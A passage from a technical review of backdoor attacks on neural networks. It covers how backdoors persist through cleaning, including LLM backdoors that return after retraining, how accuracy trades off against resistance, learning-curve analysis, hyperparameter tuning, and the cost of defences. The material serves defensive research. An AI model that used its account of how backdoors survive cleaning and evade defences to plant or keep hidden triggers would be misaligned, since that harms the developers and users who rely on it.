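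The smaller model kept more of the backdoor than the larger one in three of the four cases, and no less in the fourth. In the last two rows, the smaller model had trained on far fewer backdoor samples. More backdoor training generally made the behaviour more durable in this study, so this difference should have helped the larger model keep its backdoor. The researchers call this weak evidence because other replications with small models found backdoors that were easy to remove.

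The replication also tested whether retention depends on how far the weights move. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps. At 0.0001, removal took more than ten times as many steps. If only the total distance mattered, cutting the learning rate to a third should have roughly tripled the number of steps, so larger steps seem to disrupt a backdoor beyond what the distance alone would explain.

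### Transformers and convolutional networks

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* attributes its vision transformer's high ASR partly to the failure of unlearning to remove the trigger. But unlearning strengthens that attack, so the transformer's final ASR doesn't measure how well a backdoor resists cleaning. Final ASR also varied with the unlearning method, ranging from 47.6% to 94.2% for a single ResNet-18 on MNIST.

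*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) compares models more directly, although its attacker alters the final layers instead of poisoning the data. The owner then fine-tunes those layers on a few hundred clean images for 20 passes. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNet both kept an ASR above 99%, while ResNet-18 fell from 93.5% to 40.3%. On traffic signs, ASR fell from 70.8% to 56.2% for the transformer, from 60.8% to 21.9% for ResNet-18, and from 75.0% to 4.9% for ConvNet.

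The transformer was fairly consistent across datasets, but ConvNet's backdoor went from one of the most persistent to the least persistent when the dataset changed. ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 80.2% before the attack, so a backdoor can persist in a model that isn't especially accurate. After one pass of fine-tuning, ConvNet had regained nearly all the accuracy it lost in the attack, but its ASR was still above 99%, so an owner who checked only benign accuracy would have thought the repair had worked.

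Backdoors in transformers can also seem harder to remove because most cleaning methods were designed for convolutional networks. In the review *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), Abad and colleagues found that many defences performed worst on ViT-B/16 when tested on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, however, one defence reduced the ASR to 1% or less on every architecture tested, including ViT-B/16. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) suggests that CLIP's high capacity can make a backdoor more persistent, yet the better version of its cleaning method left a score of only 5.08% for residual backdoor behaviour on CLIP.

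### Backdoors that return

Retention can also look lower than it is, because some cleaning only suppresses a backdoor. When the Llama researchers trained their pirate models to speak normally again, the hostile behaviour came back. In some runs that used ordinary helpful answers, it disappeared early and returned later in the same training. Jin and colleagues cut the ASR of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 from 87% to 20% by removing its least active channels, but further clean fine-tuning raised it to 48%.

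A model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 20% at one moment may retain more of its backdoor than a model with an ASR of 30%. To rank models fairly, researchers would have to measure ASR after cleaning and again after further ordinary training. The models would also need to start with equal backdoor losses, not just similar ASRs. Measuring how closely clean and backdoor gradients align in each backbone would then show whether higher accuracy itself helps preserve a backdoor, or whether training on clean data changes some models in ways that leave it intact.

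## The trade-off between model quality and backdoor vulnerability

If more accurate models are sometimes easier to backdoor, a developer may have to give up some accuracy to make a model more resistant. Several experiments found that resistance did reduce accuracy, usually by a few percentage points. Others found training settings that resist a backdoor, or repairs that work against common attacks, with little loss of accuracy. The size of the loss depends on the kind of model, the strength of the attack and the defence.

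### Resistance that costs accuracy

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues concede that developers who choose a small model for its resistance to backdoors lose accuracy on the main task.

Training a model for less time can have a similar effect. Wan and colleagues found that larger language models are often easier to poison, and they tested several defenses, mainly on their 3-billion-parameter model.

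| Protection | Triggered texts misclassified | Validation accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten passes through the data) | 92.8% | – |
| Stop after two passes | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0% |
| Remove the 6.3% of samples with the highest loss and retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% |

Early stopping worked because validation accuracy rose much faster than attack success, which increased most between the third and sixth passes. Filtering out high-loss samples also worked better early in training. After two passes, half of the poisoned samples were among the 6.3% of the training set with the highest loss. By six passes the model had fitted the poisoned samples too, and removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the training set.

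Early stopping helps only if the model learns the trigger later than the ordinary task. Image models often learn the trigger first, as in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* and the ResNet-50 experiments of Jin and colleagues, and stopping their training early would reduce accuracy without removing the backdoor. The order may depend on the type of trigger. Wan and colleagues' model had to learn to let a name override the meaning of a text, on tasks it had never seen, which is probably harder than learning to recognize a fixed patch.

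A backdoor leaves benign accuracy almost unchanged, so a developer can't tell from the validation score whether the model has one. Wan and colleagues point out that the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up without knowing whether there is an attack.

### Measuring how fast a model learns a trigger

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, measure how quickly a classifier learns a backdoor by introducing the poison gradually. They give the poisoned samples a weight $\beta$, which rises from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted like any other sample). For each $\beta$, training finds the parameters $w$ that minimise

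$$L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \beta\, L_{\text{poison}}(w) + \lambda\, \Omega(w).$$

The two $L$ terms are the losses on clean and poisoned training data. $\Omega$ is a regularisation penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The backdoor learning curve shows the loss on triggered test inputs as $\beta$ increases. If it drops steeply at the start, the classifier learns the trigger even when the poisoned data contributes little to the training loss.

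This approach borrows from incremental learning, which studies how a fitted model changes as new samples enter the training set. The slope of the curve at $\beta = 0$ comes from influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how the fitted parameters would shift if a training sample counted slightly more. Adding up the influence of all the poisoned samples gives

$$\left.\frac{dL_{\text{trigger}}}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0} = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trigger}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L_{\text{poison}},$$

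where $L_{\text{trigger}}$ is the loss on triggered test inputs and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. The loss falls quickly if fitting the poison moves the parameters in a direction that also helps on new triggered inputs. Stronger regularisation makes the objective more curved, so the same poison moves the parameters less. Cinà and colleagues rescale the slope to lie between −1 and 1. A value near 0 means that the classifier barely learns the trigger, and a value near 1 means that it learns the trigger very quickly.

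The two-coordinate classifier from Manoj and Blum's theory shows why regularisation can block a trigger without harming the ordinary task. Suppose that the clean inputs lie at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$, with $x_2 = 0$. The attacker adds positive inputs with $x_2 = \eta$, labels them negative, and supplies $p$ of them for every clean input. With squared-error loss, the penalty $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ and small $p$ and $\lambda$, the backdoor works when approximately

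$$\beta\, p\, \eta^2 > \lambda.$$

With $p = 0.01$, $\eta = 1$ and the poison at full weight, any $\lambda$ above about 0.01 blocks the backdoor. Benign accuracy stays at 100%, because $w_1$ shrinks but remains positive. If the attacker doubles the size of the trigger, the developer needs a $\lambda$ of about 0.04. On real data, very strong regularisation also suppresses weights needed for the ordinary task, so the safe range has an upper limit.

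### A safe region for simple classifiers

Cinà and colleagues found such a range in practice. They tested logistic regression, ridge classifiers and support vector machines (SVMs) on pairs of classes from MNIST (such as 7 and 1), CIFAR-10 (such as airplanes and frogs) and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each pair had 1,500 training images and 500 test images. For the photographs, the classifiers used features from a pretrained AlexNet. In the main comparison, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, using a small patch for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a pattern across the whole image for Imagenette.

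The researchers tried ten hyperparameter settings for each linear classifier and 50 for an SVM with a curved decision boundary. They found a wide region of settings in which benign accuracy was high and the attack mostly failed. Learning the backdoor generally required these classifiers to increase their weights, which strong regularisation prevented. (One sentence in the paper places the region at low regularisation for linear classifiers, which contradicts its other results and its conclusion.) For the curved SVM, a smoother boundary also helped, but regularisation mattered more.

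Cinà and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. But the region shrank when they doubled the patch's width or made the pattern more visible. The developer therefore has to choose $\lambda$ without knowing how strong a trigger an attacker will use.

### No safe setting among the deep networks

The same study includes two deep networks, pretrained and then fine-tuned on all ten Imagenette classes. Neither had a safe setting.

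| Network and passes through the data | Benign accuracy, 5% poison | ASR, 5% poison | Benign accuracy, 15% poison | ASR, 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 passes | 95.9% | 41.6% | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-18, 50 passes | 97.4% | 52.6% | 97.2% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50, 10 passes | 97.8% | 72.0% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-50, 50 passes | 98.8% | 80.7% | 98.9% | 95.1% |

At both poison rates, the models with higher benign accuracy also had higher ASR, without exception. With 5% poisoning, the least accurate model was 2.9 points less accurate than the most accurate one, and its ASR was 39 points lower. This is some of the clearest evidence for a trade-off, but it doesn't show that accuracy itself makes a network vulnerable, because the more accurate models were also larger or trained for longer.

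It also doesn't show that deep networks have no safe region, because Cinà and colleagues varied only the network and the number of passes, not the strength of the regularisation that had protected the simpler classifiers. A fair test would vary that strength on one ResNet to see whether ASR falls before accuracy does at any setting.

The backdoor slope is also less useful for deep networks. The influence formula is unstable for them, so the researchers estimated the slope by giving the poison a small weight and measuring the change in loss. At the smallest weight, the estimate for ResNet-18 after ten passes was 0.9955 at both poison rates, even though the ASR was 42% at one rate and 88% at the other. The rescaling compresses all steep slopes towards 1, which hides differences between vulnerable models.

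### Tuning the whole training pipeline

Developers already search for the hyperparameters that give the best accuracy. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) adds backdoor resistance to that search. It measures resistance by the resistance point, roughly the poison rate at which ASR is halfway between its lowest and highest values. A fair comparison of backbones would need a similar threshold, but *Mithridates* uses the resistance point to compare training settings.

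The developer doesn't know which trigger an attacker will use, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov test with one that is easy to learn, a patch that covers 5% of the input. They argue that any realistic trigger is harder to learn and so has a higher resistance point. In their CIFAR-10 example, the resistance point for the easy patch was 0.006%, or three images.

The method first finds settings that give good accuracy and measures their resistance point. It then poisons the training data at twice that rate and searches for new settings. One version of the search maximises

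$$\alpha \times \text{benign accuracy} - (1-\alpha) \times \text{ASR}.$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$ according to how much accuracy they would give up for backdoor resistance. A developer willing to lose 3 points of accuracy to lower ASR by 100 points would set $\alpha$ to 100/103, or about 0.97.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that the new settings made models three to five times as resistant to several kinds of backdoor, with only a slight loss of accuracy. The gain can be small in absolute terms. If the CIFAR-10 model became that much more resistant, the attacker would need 9 to 15 images instead of three.

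Making a model more resistant to backdoors may reduce its accuracy only slightly, because accuracy and resistance depend on different settings. On CIFAR-10, the choice of optimiser had an importance score of 0.36 for accuracy but only 0.05 for the easy trigger, while momentum scored 0.01 for accuracy and 0.07 for the trigger. A developer can therefore change accuracy or resistance to some extent without much effect on the other, though the extent varies with the task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that longer training and larger models raise accuracy but also help a model learn backdoors.

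It is less certain that their patch is easier to learn than any realistic trigger. Feng and colleagues' attack exceeded 90% ASR at a poison rate of at most 0.01%, not far above the 0.006% for the patch. The two studies used different thresholds, but the figures suggest that an optimised trigger could be almost as easy to learn as the patch.

### What defences cost and what they remove

A developer can also keep an accurate model and apply a defence to it. In TrojanZoo, Pang and colleagues measured how much defences reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table below gives this reduction for a model without a backdoor and the ASR that remained for three attacks.

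| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | BadNets | Latent Backdoor | Input-Model Co-optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Average predictions over noisy copies of the input | 0.3 | 92.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Shrink and re-enlarge the input | 4.0 | 91.1% | 95.9% | 99.8% |
| Reconstruct the input with a second network | 11.2 | 87.3% | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| Prune rarely used neurons, then fine-tune | 0.1 | 10.4% | 72.4% | 73.1% |
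| Adversarial retraining | 11.1 | 10.1% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

Adversarial retraining teaches a model to keep its prediction when an input changes slightly in the most damaging direction. It reduced the ASR of all eight attacks in the benchmark to about chance level or below, but lowered benign accuracy by about 11 points. Pruning with fine-tuning barely lowered accuracy and reduced the ASR of five attacks to 13.4% or less. The other three, including the last two in the table, still had an ASR of 59% to 73%.

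Pang and colleagues conclude that accuracy trades off against robustness. This holds for the choice between pruning and adversarial retraining, but losing more accuracy doesn't always bring more protection. Reconstructing the input reduced accuracy as much as adversarial retraining did and left most of the BadNets backdoor in place.

Pruning and fine-tuning a ResNet-18 is also a better defence against BadNets than choosing a weaker backbone. The repaired model would still be about 95.3% accurate, compared with 92.44% for the undefended VGG-13. Results on stronger backbones are mixed. One defence in the 2025 review by Abad and colleagues worked on every ImageNet architecture tested, but Verma and colleagues' image-text models with stronger pretraining were difficult to clean.

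The benchmark figures also apply only to attackers who don't anticipate the defence. When Pang and colleagues adapted Input-Model Co-optimization to four defences, including adversarial retraining, the attack did much better against each. In another test, they used a detection tool that identified a backdoor in only one of a model's ten classes. After they trained the model to ignore a known trigger, the tool found small triggers for all ten classes, each with an ASR above 90%.

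Backdoor defences can lower accuracy for a few users while barely affecting average accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave one honest participant in federated learning 588 correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes. A defence called Krum, which keeps only the model update closest to the others, rejected the attacker's updates but also this participant's. The shared model then did poorly on WOW Airlines planes. Adding noise to the shared model also weakened the backdoor, but lowered accuracy on Southwest planes more than on the test set as a whole.

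### A worked choice between two models

Suppose a developer has to choose between two backdoored models and can't repair either. Model A is 2.93 points more accurate than model B, which is the accuracy gap between ResNet-18 and VGG-13 in TrojanZoo. Assume that A's attack success rate (ASR) is 10 points higher. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that carry the trigger, and let one successful attack do as much damage as $k$ ordinary errors.

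On ordinary inputs, B makes 2.93 more errors per hundred. On triggered inputs, A lets through 10 more attacks per hundred, each costing $k$. B is the better choice when

$$10kq > 2.93(1-q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{2.93}{2.93 + 10k}.$$

The same calculation for the least and most accurate networks of Cinà and colleagues shows how much the answer depends on the ASR gap:

| Accuracy gap and ASR gap (points) | $k=1$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ |
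|---|---|---|---|
| 2.93 and 10 (assumed) | 22.7% | 2.8% | 0.29% |
| 2.93 and 39.04 (ResNets, 5% poison) | 7.0% | 0.74% | 0.075% |
| 3.22 and 7.05 (ResNets, 15% poison) | 31.4% | 4.4% | 0.45% |

The less accurate model is rarely worth choosing if an attack does no more harm than an ordinary mistake. But if an attack does a hundred times as much harm, a few triggered inputs per thousand can justify choosing that model.

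These thresholds assume that a backdoor exists. If the developer puts the chance of one at only 1%, each threshold becomes 100 times as high. With the assumed 10-point gap and $k = 100$, B would then be better only if an attacker who had planted a backdoor put the trigger on more than 29% of inputs, and with $k = 1$ B would never be better.

### Why the average can mislead

The calculation treats $q$ and $k$ as fixed, but the attacker controls both. An attacker can leave the trigger unused for months and then apply it once, to the input where an error does the most harm. The average share of triggered inputs would be close to zero, and no one could predict the damage from past traffic.

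Lowering ASR from 90% to 80% offers little protection against an attacker who can try again and needs only one success. If attempts on different inputs succeed independently, two attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success at 90% ASR and a 96% chance at 80%. Lowering ASR almost to zero would protect much more.

The attacker may also be able to add more poison. In the experiments of Cinà and colleagues, raising the poison rate from 5% to 15% more than cancelled the benefit of choosing the less accurate model. The least vulnerable network had an ASR of 88.0% at 15% poison, compared with 80.7% for the most vulnerable network at 5%.

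### Checking where the data come from

Limiting how much poison gets into the training set may therefore matter more than the choice of backbone. Developers can do this without giving up a better architecture, and it can work against triggers that nobody has tested. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest quotas for each contributor and more reliable data sources, and Wan and colleagues call for more attention to where training data comes from.

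Quotas also make tuning more useful. If a model learns the trigger from three images and tuning makes it five times as resistant, the attacker needs 15 images. With a limit of one image per account, the attacker then needs 15 accounts instead of three. Without a quota, one account could supply all 15 images.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also propose adding trusted data to lower the share of poisoned samples. That may not help much with language models, since extra clean text did little to weaken the attack in experiments by Souly and colleagues. If the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share, the developer has to keep them out of the training data rather than dilute them.

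Excluding unreliable sources can also reduce accuracy, because the model trains on less data or less varied data. A developer can measure this loss by training with and without the source. Provenance checks on the developer's own data don't protect against a backdoor in a downloaded pretrained model. In that case the developer needs to know who trained the model and on what data, and may still have to accept the accuracy loss from a defence such as pruning or adversarial retraining.
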